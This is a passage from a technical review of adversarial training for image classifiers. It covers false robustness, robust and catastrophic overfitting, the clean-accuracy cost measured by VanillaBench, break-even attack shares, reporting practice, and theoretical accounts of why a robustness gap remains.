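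Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable if accuracy under PGD was at least 8 points above accuracy under Square. The table shows how many of ten CIFAR-100 runs were unstable at a learning rate of 0.1.

| Trade-off weight | Batches of 128 | Batches of 256 | Batches of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Low weights, small batches and high learning rates all increase the risk of unstable runs. With a weight of 3 and batches of 128, lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 reduced the number of unstable runs from ten to none. More classes also seem to increase the risk. On CIFAR-10, one of six runs was unstable at a weight of 1 and none at 3 or 6, whereas on TinyImageNet all three runs at a weight of 3 were unstable. A developer who tries several weights to trace the Pareto front will therefore try some of the risky settings, and may mistake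 a false result for an unusually good trade-off.

Li and colleagues blame the TRADES penalty, which compares two outputs of the same network. Training can lower this penalty by making the network stable, but also by making the loss around each picture so rugged that the training attack fails. In some epochs, the unstable network classified attacked training pictures more accurately than clean ones, which is a warning sign.

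They also measured whether attacks had finished their work. The first-order stationary condition (FOSC) estimates how much further the loss could rise within the budget if the slopes stayed as they are at the attack's last picture, xₖ:

FOSC = ε · ‖∇L(xₖ)‖₁ − (xₖ − x) · ∇L(xₖ)

Suppose a picture has two colour values, the budget is 0.1 and the slopes at xₖ are 2 and −1. If the attack has raised the first value by 0.1 and lowered the second by 0.1, FOSC is 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, and the attack has nothing left to gain. If it has raised both by 0.1, FOSC is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so the attack stopped at a poor point. In unstable runs, FOSC jumped within a single epoch while accuracy under PGD barely changed.

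FOSC cannot replace the comparison with Square because it is also zero when the gradient is zero. It would miss a network like defence A, where Square lowered accuracy to 48% but APGD-CE left it at 80%.

When FOSC passes a threshold, Li and colleagues add random noise to the first ten batches of the next epoch, which pushes the network out of the rugged region. This raised average accuracy under AutoAttack from 12.92% to 19.99% with the same seeds that had produced unstable networks. Accuracy under PGD fell from 27.63% to 24.50%, as expected when false robustness disappears. Adversarial weight perturbation did not solve the problem.

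Running PGD at one or two perturbation budgets larger than the training budget is an additional check that takes little compute. If accuracy hardly falls, as with CA-AT, the attack is probably failing.

### When training goes on too long

Extra epochs rarely do much harm in ordinary training, but in adversarial training they can reduce robust accuracy on test images. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) tracked a CIFAR-10 network whose robust test accuracy peaked at 56.8%, shortly after the first cut in the learning rate at epoch 100. By the end of training it had fallen to 48.6%, although robust accuracy on the training images kept improving. They call this robust overfitting and found it on every data set they tried. The table gives accuracy under PGD, calculated from their error rates.

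| Data and l-infinity budget | Best epoch | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 |

In robust overfitting, robust accuracy falls on validation images and the gap between it and robust accuracy on training images grows. The remedy is early stopping, which keeps the model from the epoch that did best on validation images. Rice and colleagues also tried smoother learning-rate schedules, penalties on large parameters and several kinds of data augmentation, but none clearly improved on early stopping alone. Adding unlabelled images could do better at some epochs, but the results varied widely between epochs.

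Robust overfitting also distorts comparisons between methods. In Zhang and colleagues' original comparison, TRADES led plain adversarial training by more than nine points. But the TRADES result came from an early epoch, and when Rice and colleagues trained it to the end, its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. Plain adversarial training with early stopping matched the published TRADES figure. The two methods are also close under AutoAttack, at 53.42% for Rice and colleagues' network and 53.08% for TRADES. Much of the apparent gain from the new loss therefore came from stopping training early.

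Rice and colleagues picked the best epoch using the test set, so their peak figures are slightly too high.

### Sudden collapse in single-step training

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, showed that training with cheap one-step attacks can work on CIFAR-10 if each attack starts from a random point within the budget. It can also fail completely, as their results under a 50-step PGD attack show:

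| Starting point of the training attack | Step size | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 8/255 | 85.18 | 0.00 |
| Random | 8/255 | 85.32 | 44.01 |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.81 | 46.06 |
| Random | 16/255 | 86.05 | 0.00 |

The first two networks differ by only 0.14 points in clean accuracy, so the problem can't be detected from clean accuracy alone. Each network took about 12 minutes to train, while seven-step PGD training with the same speed-ups took 69 minutes and reached 50.69% robust accuracy.

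This failure is called catastrophic overfitting, and SORA aims to prevent it. It differs from robust overfitting in speed and cause, because the network adapts to the training attack rather than to the training pictures. In an example from *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), accuracy under FGSM jumped around epoch 13 on both training and test pictures, so a sharp rise in accuracy under the training attack is a reason to stop and check. Running PGD on a few hundred validation pictures after each epoch would catch the collapse at once, but going back to an earlier epoch only partly fixes the damage. For the first network in the table, early stopping gave 38.86% robust accuracy and only 71.14% clean accuracy.

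In *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) link the collapse to pictures on which the network has little confidence in the correct label. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, divided each batch into four groups by confidence, and doubled the attack budget to 16/255 for one group while leaving the others at 8/255. Training stayed stable when the stronger attacks hit the most confident group, but was much more prone to collapse when they hit the least confident group, which consisted mostly of misclassified pictures. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the network cannot learn the content of such pictures under a strong attack and learns the pattern of the attack instead.

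In a finer test with 32 groups, Zhao and colleagues halved the budget for only the least confident group. Clean accuracy rose by 1.06 points and accuracy under PGD by 0.47. This is compatible with the results of Wang, Zou and colleagues, who developed MART and found that robustness dropped sharply when they left misclassified pictures unattacked. They removed the attack entirely from 13% of the training pictures, whereas Zhao and colleagues only weakened it for about 3% of each batch.

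The experiment shows that strong attacks on uncertain pictures can trigger a collapse. It doesn't show that these pictures cause every collapse at the normal budget, and it covers only one network design on one data set. Zhao and colleagues used the finding to build a training method with softened labels and budgets between 4/255 and 12/255. The method reached 59.33% accuracy under 50-step PGD, compared with 55.41% for TDAT, an earlier one-step method. Gains under PGD should be interpreted cautiously, however, because accuracy can be much lower under AutoAttack. In the same tests, MART reached 54.83% under ten-step PGD but only 47.74% under AutoAttack.

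### Early evidence on the accuracy cost

In 2018, Dong Su and colleagues compared 18 ImageNet networks and found that the more accurate ones could generally be fooled by smaller changes to an image. All 18 had been trained in the ordinary way, so the comparison could not show how much accuracy networks lose through robust training.

In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) measured how much adversarial training worsens robots' performance, testing 456 models on three tasks. In the first task, networks learned from a human driver's summer and winter trips, then steered a simulated car. Most ordinarily trained networks completed all 200 test runs in those seasons without leaving the road, but none of the networks trained at the larger attack budgets drove safely. Adversarial training made driving even worse in autumn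 and at night, conditions missing from the training data.

In the second task, a network recognised hand gestures that switch a robot's operating mode. Earlier trials with the robot had suggested that the network needs more than 90% validation accuracy. Lechner and colleagues fine-tuned existing image networks on about 2,000 pictures and collected a separate test set. A ResNet-50 reached 93.5% test accuracy after ordinary training. After adversarial training at budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 brightness steps, it reached 86.1%, 76.0%, 68.6% and 51.8%.

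In the third task, a robot navigated by laser scanner, and the training guaranteed that it would never drive into an obstacle in front of it. The guarantee lowered validation accuracy from about 85% to 79% at best, just below the 80% the robot needs.

Lechner and colleagues conclude that the lost accuracy outweighs the gains from better methods by an order of magnitude, though one of their results is more encouraging. The largest vision transformer, trained at a budget of 8 with adversarial weight perturbation, had 88.9% test accuracy and 89.7% robust accuracy on the validation images. The same design had only 85.9% test accuracy after ordinary training, so by that comparison robust training did not reduce accuracy. But a smaller transformer with ordinary training had 94.1% test accuracy, 5.2 points more than the robust one. The attack was also simple, so the robust accuracy figure is probably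 too high.

### Comparing 186 robust models with ordinary ones

Papers on robust training seldom report what an ordinary network achieves on the same task. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) supplies this figure for 186 robust models listed on RobustBench. Its baselines include the best ordinary model on public leaderboards, the best up to the year the robust model appeared, the leaderboard median, and an ordinary model with the same architecture. The table shows how many points of clean accuracy the robust models lose on average.

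| Track | Models | Against the best ordinary model | Against the median | Same or similar architecture | Exactly the same architecture (number of models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 12.01 | 11.41 | 7.59 | 7.92 (41) |
| CIFAR-10, l-2 0.5 | 20 | 7.71 | 7.11 | 3.50 | 4.04 (9) |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 29.47 | 24.34 | 17.47 | 13.96 (10) |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 17.88 | 9.48 | 8.52 | 8.52 (30) |

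The last column comes closest to the effect of robust training itself, with a mean drop in accuracy of 4.0 to 14.0 points. The comparison with the best ordinary model also includes the effect of better designs, and is often more relevant to someone choosing a model to deploy. Comparing with the best ordinary model of the same year instead makes almost no difference, because the leading CIFAR models date from 2020 or earlier.

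The gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary models has narrowed. On ImageNet, the robust models of 2019 averaged 62.56% clean accuracy, 25 points behind the best ordinary model of the time. Those of 2024 averaged 77.35%, about 14 points behind. On CIFAR-10, the gap fell from 12 points to 8 over the same period.

About half of the architecture matches are approximate, because nobody has published an ordinary accuracy for some of the large networks that robustness researchers use. At least one approximation is wrong. The best CIFAR-100 model supposedly trails its match by 20.21 points, which implies that the match has an ordinary accuracy of 95.34%. Bunzel uses that same figure for the design on CIFAR-10. The exact matches are therefore more reliable for CIFAR-100, although there are only ten.

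Even exact matches differ in their training recipes. Bunzel took the ordinary models' accuracies from papers and public model collections, while many robust models were trained for longer or on more images. For many ImageNet designs, he deliberately used the original recipe rather than a later, better one, which makes the accuracy lost to robustness look smaller. The paper's tables also seem more reliable than its figure captions. One caption lists the clean accuracy of every robust CIFAR-10 model as below 64%, but the ten most robust average 93.65% in the tables.

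The newest model in the comparison is from 2024, so any later progress is missing. In *Generalist++*, from 2025, the two-copy method falls about 4 points short of Bunzel's ordinary baseline for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, which is 93.02%, and plain adversarial training falls about 9 points short. The recipes differ here too, so only the gap between the two methods is reliable.

### When robustness pays for itself

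Suppose that attackers alter a share q of the inputs and that every error costs the same. The robust model is better if its gain on attacked inputs exceeds its loss on the others:

q · gain in robust accuracy > (1 − q) · loss of clean accuracy

The two sides are equal at

break-even share = loss / (loss + gain)

The table applies this to the most robust model on each VanillaBench track and the best ordinary model for the same data. All four robust models use MeanSparse, which filters out small variations in a network's features. The calculation assumes that the ordinary models have 0% robust accuracy. That is typical of ordinary training, but nobody measured it for these comparisons.

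| Track | Clean, robust model | AutoAttack, robust model | Clean, ordinary model | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 93.60 | 75.28 | 99.50 | 7.3% |
| CIFAR-10, l-2 0.5 | 95.51 | 87.28 | 99.50 | 4.4% |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 75.13 | 44.78 | 96.08 | 31.9% |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 78.80 | 62.12 | 91.00 | 16.4% |

In the first row, the loss is 5.90 points and the gain is 75.28, so the break-even share is 5.90/(5.90 + 75.28), or 7.3%. If attackers alter less than 7.3% of inputs, the ordinary model makes fewer errors overall.

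The break-even share depends more on the choice of ordinary model than on a few points of robust accuracy. It is 7.5% with the 73.10% accuracy that the first model keeps under RobustBench's stronger attack. It drops to 3.1% if the alternative is an ordinary network with 96.0% accuracy, the median of Bunzel's matched baselines for this track.

The assumption that all errors are equally harmful is often wrong. A forbidden picture that an attacker gets past a filter may do far more harm than an ordinary mistake. If an error on an attacked input does ten times as much harm as one on a clean input, the gain counts ten times as much, and the break-even share falls to 0.8% on CIFAR-10 and 1.9% on ImageNet. In a robot that almost nobody attacks, ordinary mistakes may be the more harmful ones, which would raise the share.

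AutoAttack also assumes an attacker who knows the whole network. An ordinary model keeps some accuracy against weaker attackers, so the gain from robust training is smaller. If the ordinary CIFAR-10 model kept 40% accuracy against them and the robust one kept 80%, the break-even share would be 12.9%.

### What a report should contain

A reader can check the gain and the cost if the report on a robust network gives:

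- its clean accuracy, next to that of an ordinary network with the same design, data and training length, and that of the best ordinary model available for the task;
- the norm and the budget, with evidence that pictures altered this much still fit their labels;
- robust accuracy under AutoAttack, with the result of each of the four attacks and the number of test pictures;
- accuracy under PGD at the training budget and at larger ones, as a check for false robustness;
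- the result of an adapted attack, if any part of the network is random or blocks gradients;
- robust accuracy at the chosen epoch and at the end of training, and which pictures the developer used to choose the epoch;
- the number of runs, the spread between them, and any runs that collapsed;
- extra training pictures, and the computation needed for training and for each answer;
- the break-even share of attacked inputs, with the assumed cost of each kind of error.

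## Why a gap remains after training

The best robust networks still misclassify about a quarter of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures. People recognise most of those pictures, so the conflict that Tsipras and colleagues built into their data can't explain all the mistakes. A better classifier apparently exists, and researchers have proposed three reasons why training doesn't produce it. Training may be unable to compute such a network, the networks may be too small, or they may confidently assign each class to far too many inputs. These reasons suggest different next steps and rest on different kinds of evidence.

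### A task that defeats any fixed architecture

Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021), in *The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI*, proved a theorem about ReLU networks whose architecture, meaning the number of layers and of neurons in each, stays fixed. They constructed a task with two labels in which the correct label depends only on the first input value, x₁. With one choice of their settings, the inputs lie at

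x₁ = 1/(k + 0.5), for k = 1, 2, 3, …

or 0.667, 0.400, 0.286, 0.222 and so on, and the labels alternate: 0, 1, 0, 1. The second value, x₂, gives the answer away. It is 0 whenever the label is 0, and a small number δ whenever the label is 1.

A network of any size can get every example right by computing x₂/δ. But if δ is 0.015, an attacker who lowers x₂ by 0.015 makes every 1 look like a 0. A stable network can't rely on x₂ and has to compute the label from x₁, which takes many neurons. Each ReLU neuron adds a kink to the output, so the output is a series of straight pieces as x₁ varies. Each piece can cross the threshold between the labels at most once, so if many inputs with alternating labels lie on the same piece, the network gets about half of them wrong. With one hidden layer of 100 neurons there are at most 101 pieces, and 303 inputs with alternating labels are enough to force an error.

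The theorem says that for any architecture and any budget ε, there are data distributions of this kind for which, given enough random training and test examples, the following holds with high probability:

- some network with that architecture labels every training and test example correctly;
- every network with that architecture gets at least q examples wrong after an attacker adds the same small change, smaller than ε, to all of them;
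- a network whose size depends on the data labels every example correctly and keeps doing so under sufficiently small changes.

The second statement applies to every network with the given architecture, however it was trained, so adversarial training cannot remove the instability. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that nothing can remove it while the architecture stays fixed, and that adding training data can make it worse.

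### How much this says about photographs

The theorem applies only if the number of training and test examples together is at least

C · max( 1/p³, ( q · (N₁ + 1)(N₂ + 1)… )^(3/2) )

where p is the permitted chance that the statements fail, N₁, N₂ and so on are the numbers of neurons in the hidden layers, and C is a constant. The conditions in the proof put C at about 4 million. For a single hidden layer of 100 neurons and one guaranteed error (q = 1), this means about 4 billion examples. Much of that is slack in the proof, since 303 well-chosen inputs would do. Depth is a more serious obstacle. With ten hidden layers of 100 neurons, the argument needs more than 10^20 alternating inputs, because each added layer can multiply the number of straight pieces. A fixed network of ordinary depth may therefore be large enough for any data set that anyone will ever collect.

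The theorem also guarantees failure on only a small share of examples. Raising q from one to ten takes about 32 times as many examples, so this share shrinks as the data grow. A robust accuracy of 99.99% would be consistent with the theorem, but the networks it is supposed to explain are at about 75%.

Photographs also differ from the constructed task in how far apart the classes lie. In the constructed task, the true label changes within 8/255 of each input from the fourth on, and this distance keeps shrinking for later inputs. The stable network in the third statement is therefore guaranteed to withstand only minute changes to x₁. In CIFAR-10, by contrast, Yang and colleagues found no two training pictures from different classes closer than 0.21.

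The most direct evidence on this point is the network trained with the test pictures included. An ordinary algorithm with a fixed architecture found a network that was accurate and apparently stable on those pictures, but it can't find one that stays accurate and stable on pictures that weren't used in training.

The theorem gives a clear example of how training goes wrong. Accuracy and stability do not conflict in the constructed data, yet a network of limited size does best by relying on a fragile feature, much as Ilyas and colleagues found in real pictures. A developer who suspects this problem can enlarge the network as the data grow and check whether robust accuracy on the training pictures improves.

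### Networks that exist but that no algorithm can find

A related line of work asks whether an algorithm could find a good network even with unlimited time. Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022), in *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks*, studied this for problems in scientific computing, such as reconstructing an image from a limited number of measurements, as a medical scanner does. The preprint, *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?*, states the result in terms of correct digits. For any whole number K above 2, there are well-behaved problems for which a good network exists, but

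- no training algorithm, even one that makes random choices, can compute a network correct to K digits with a probability above one half;
- some algorithm can reach K − 1 digits, but there is no limit to how much training data it may need;
- some algorithm can reach K − 2 digits with a small, fixed amount of data.

K can be as low as 3, so the barrier need not concern only digits that nobody cares about.

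Bastounis and colleagues proved a similar result for classification. Their task shows that the difficulty arises because a computer can read only finitely many digits of a real number. The rule x₂/δ fits all the labels if δ is above zero, however tiny, but if δ is exactly zero, x₂ contains no information and a small network cannot fit them. An algorithm that has read a million digits of x₂ and found only zeros still cannot determine whether δ is zero. For any algorithm with this limit, there are training sets on which its outputs are wrong by nearly a quarter with probability arbitrarily close to one half.

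Later work has narrowed what these results mean in practice. *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* (Boche, Fojtik and colleagues, 2024) proves that no algorithm can exactly recover every network from examples of its outputs. But it also proves that some algorithm can fit the training outputs to any chosen precision if a network of the given design produced the data. This is an easier problem than the one Bastounis and colleagues set, because the algorithm may assume that a fit exists. However, the algorithm is impractical, and the guarantee covers only the training examples.

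More importantly for images, Boche and colleagues show that these barriers do not arise when inputs and parameters take values from a discrete set. A stored photograph has 256 brightness levels per colour value, so a classifier never has to decide whether a value is exactly zero or just extremely close to it. Part of the problem remains in the rounding itself, because no algorithm can always decide which rounded value faithfully represents a real number, but the camera has already rounded the values in a photograph.

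*Computability of Optimizers* (Lee, Boche and Kutyniok, 2023) shows that for many optimisation problems, an algorithm can compute the lowest achievable loss but cannot even approximate the parameters that achieve it. In training, those are the parameters of the best network. But a developer needs only a network that works, and two networks with very different parameters can compute nearly the same function.

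There are also positive results for image reconstruction. *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction* (2020) points to FIRENET, a network designed by Colbrook and colleagues that is provably accurate and stable if the images have a known structure, such as having only a few large components at each level of detail. The lesson is to look for structure of this kind and build it into the method. This is much harder for classification, because nobody has found a comparably precise description of what distinguishes photographs of cats.

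### A lower limit on size

Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, related the number of parameters in a network to how smooth it can be. Suppose that a network with p parameters fits n training examples, each with d input values, and that it fits them so closely that it must have learned some of the random noise in the labels. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they proved that

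Lipschitz constant ≥ √( n · d / p )

A network can fit n labels with roughly n parameters, but at that size its Lipschitz constant is at least about √d. Lowering the constant to about 1 takes n · d parameters, d times as many.

The proof starts from the fact that a smooth function is nearly constant on typical inputs when the input dimension d is high. If the function has Lipschitz constant L and the inputs have length about 1, its values mostly stay within about L/√d of their average. To fit label noise, however, the function has to rise and fall at exactly the right examples. The chance that one particular function does this for n examples is about e^(−n·d/L²). A family with p adjustable parameters contains roughly e^p noticeably different functions, so one of them is likely to succeed only if p is at least about n·d/L². Solving for L gives the law, which says that L must be at least about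 √(n·d/p).

A smooth function can fit arbitrary labels by placing a small bump at each of the n training examples. Each bump's location takes d numbers to specify, so the locations take n · d numbers in total.

For CIFAR-10, n · d is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. The table shows the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant for networks of several sizes, ignoring constant factors and assuming training on the 50,000 original images. The last column replaces 3,072 with 20, a rough estimate of how many dimensions the images in one class really have.

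| Parameters | Example | Limit with d = 3,072 | Limit with d = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | one per picture | 55 | 4.5 |
| 56 million | WideResNet-40-10 | 1.7 | 0.13 |
| 154 million | n · d | 1.0 | 0.08 |
| 366 million | WideResNet-94-16 | 0.65 | 0.05 |

For several reasons, the law doesn't establish 154 million parameters as the size at which a CIFAR-10 network can become robust.

The target of 1 is arbitrary. Once the average colour value is subtracted, a CIFAR-10 picture typically has a length of about 14. The largest change within the 8/255 budget has a length of 1.7, about an eighth of that. A score that starts at 1 and must not reach 0 within this distance can therefore have a Lipschitz constant of up to 8 in the law's units. Under the law, the network then needs only about 2.4 million parameters, though the constants the law omits could make this figure much higher or lower.

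The effective dimension matters just as much. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are similar, so the images do not spread evenly across all 3,072 dimensions. If the effective dimension is 20, n · d falls from 154 million to 1 million. Bubeck and Sellke made this kind of correction when they compared their law with experiments on MNIST. No one knows the right value for CIFAR-10, and an estimate made for another purpose may not be the value the theorem requires.

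The law applies only to networks that fit label noise. The limit weakens as the noise decreases and disappears when there is none. Few CIFAR-10 labels are wrong, and a network that trains on hundreds of millions of generated pictures, using each only once or twice, has little opportunity to memorise wrong labels. The law may therefore set no limit at all for the best robust networks. In addition, the Lipschitz constant measures the network's steepest slope across all possible inputs, whereas robust accuracy depends only on how the network behaves near actual pictures.

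Experiments suggest that limited size held back small networks but is no longer the main obstacle. Mądry and colleagues' smallest networks predicted the same class for every picture. The WideResNet-40-10 that Yang and colleagues trained adversarially has about 50 million parameters, which was enough to make it robust on most of its training pictures, but not on most new ones. Adding parameters would help only to the extent that larger networks also do better on new pictures, and the scaling formula of Bartoldson and colleagues predicts a plateau even for networks of unlimited size.

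Before training a larger network, a developer can compare robust accuracy on the training and validation images. If it is low even on the training images, a larger network or a better optimiser is worth trying. If it is high on the training images but low on the validation images, more or better data should come first.

### What a network accepts as a cat

Salvatore and colleagues look for the cause in the set of all possible pictures to which a network gives a particular class a probability above 0.9. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for that class, and it includes far more than photographs.

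To sample from the set, the researchers started with a picture of random noise. Their program repeatedly changed the picture in the direction that raised the log-probability of a class such as "cat", clipped any colour value outside the range 0 to 1, and stopped once the probability passed 0.9. For an ordinary network, the result still looks like noise, although the network gives "cat" a probability above 0.9. The researchers collected up to a million such pictures per class and estimated in two ways how many dimensions the pictures occupy.

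The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread over different directions. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the main directions, it is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

For variances of 4, 1 and 1, this gives 36/18 = 2, and for three equal variances it gives 3.

The nearest-neighbour estimate of dimension uses the distances from each sample to its closest and second-closest neighbours. The second distance is typically twice the first on a line, but only 3.5% larger in 20 dimensions. The estimate is too low when the true dimension is high, because covering a high-dimensional set densely would take an extremely large number of samples.

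| CIFAR-10, 3,072 colour values | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs in one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Ordinary network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Most robust networks tested | about 250 | about 150 |

The figures of 3,060 and 20 come from different measures, so 3,060 should be compared with 10, and 500 with 20. Both gaps are large, and the gap on ImageNet is larger. There, the set for an ordinary ResNet-50 has a participation ratio above 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. CLIP gives a similar result, and its set for a string of meaningless letters is about as large as its set for "a photo of a bedroom".

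Salvatore and colleagues argue that this explains adversarial examples. If the "cat" set extends in nearly every direction, every picture of a dog is close to some part of it. They predicted that more robust networks would have sets with fewer dimensions, and that these sets would lie farther from random starting points. Both predictions held across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, and the same pattern appeared in a smaller group of ImageNet networks. In the most robust networks, people could recognise samples from a few of the classes with the lowest dimensions as horses, dogs or deer.

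### Correlation and cause

These measurements show that robustness and low dimension occur together. Salvatore and colleagues go further and say that robustness cannot be achieved without reducing the dimension. Their support for a causal link is a simplified model in which the set is an ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random among D = 3,072. The expected squared distance from a random picture to the ellipsoid contains the term

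(D − d)/6

which falls steadily as d rises. In their simulation, the squared distance drops from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for one with all 3,072 dimensions. The direction is right, but the size of the effect is not enough. The budget of 8/255 allows a squared distance of at most 3, so even the full-dimensional ellipsoid is usually out of the attacker's reach. The shape and position of the set must matter as well as its dimension.

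The correlation across real networks could also have other causes. Robust networks are less confident, typically giving the right class a probability of 60% to 70% on photographs they classify correctly, whereas ordinary networks often give 95% or more. A threshold of 0.9 therefore selects unusually extreme inputs for a robust network but typical ones for an ordinary network, which might account for some of the difference in dimension. The sampling also differed, because the more robust networks often needed added noise or momentum before the search succeeded, and for two combinations of network and class it never succeeded. Causation could also run the other way. In a stable network, each small step changes the probability only a little, so the search has to travel farther and build up more structure before it reaches 0.9.

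Low dimension can't guarantee robustness, because dividing all of a network's scores by ten leaves its true robust accuracy unchanged but greatly reduces the number of inputs that reach a probability of 0.9. A network can also be robust with a higher dimension. One of the 18 networks has 43% robust accuracy, yet its participation ratio for frogs is 3,016, only slightly below the ordinary network's.

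Strictly speaking, a robust network's set can't have a low dimension either. If a network confidently recognises a cat and stays confident under every change of up to 8/255, its set contains a small region around that picture that extends in all 3,072 directions. People also still see a cat when every pixel has faint noise. Collections of photographs have a low dimension partly because they don't include such noisy versions. Faint noise affects the participation ratio less than the nearest-neighbour estimate, because it adds little variance.

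None of the 18 networks had been trained to reduce the dimension of these sets, so the next step is to test whether doing so improves robust accuracy. An experiment could, for example, penalise high confidence on the noise-like samples while keeping the architecture, data and attack budget the same. The networks compared should have matching confidence on photographs, so that rescaled scores can't produce the effect. If accuracy under AutoAttack then rises without a loss of clean accuracy, the geometric explanation gives developers a new training target. If the dimension falls but robust accuracy doesn't change, the dimension is correlated with robustness but doesn't cause it.
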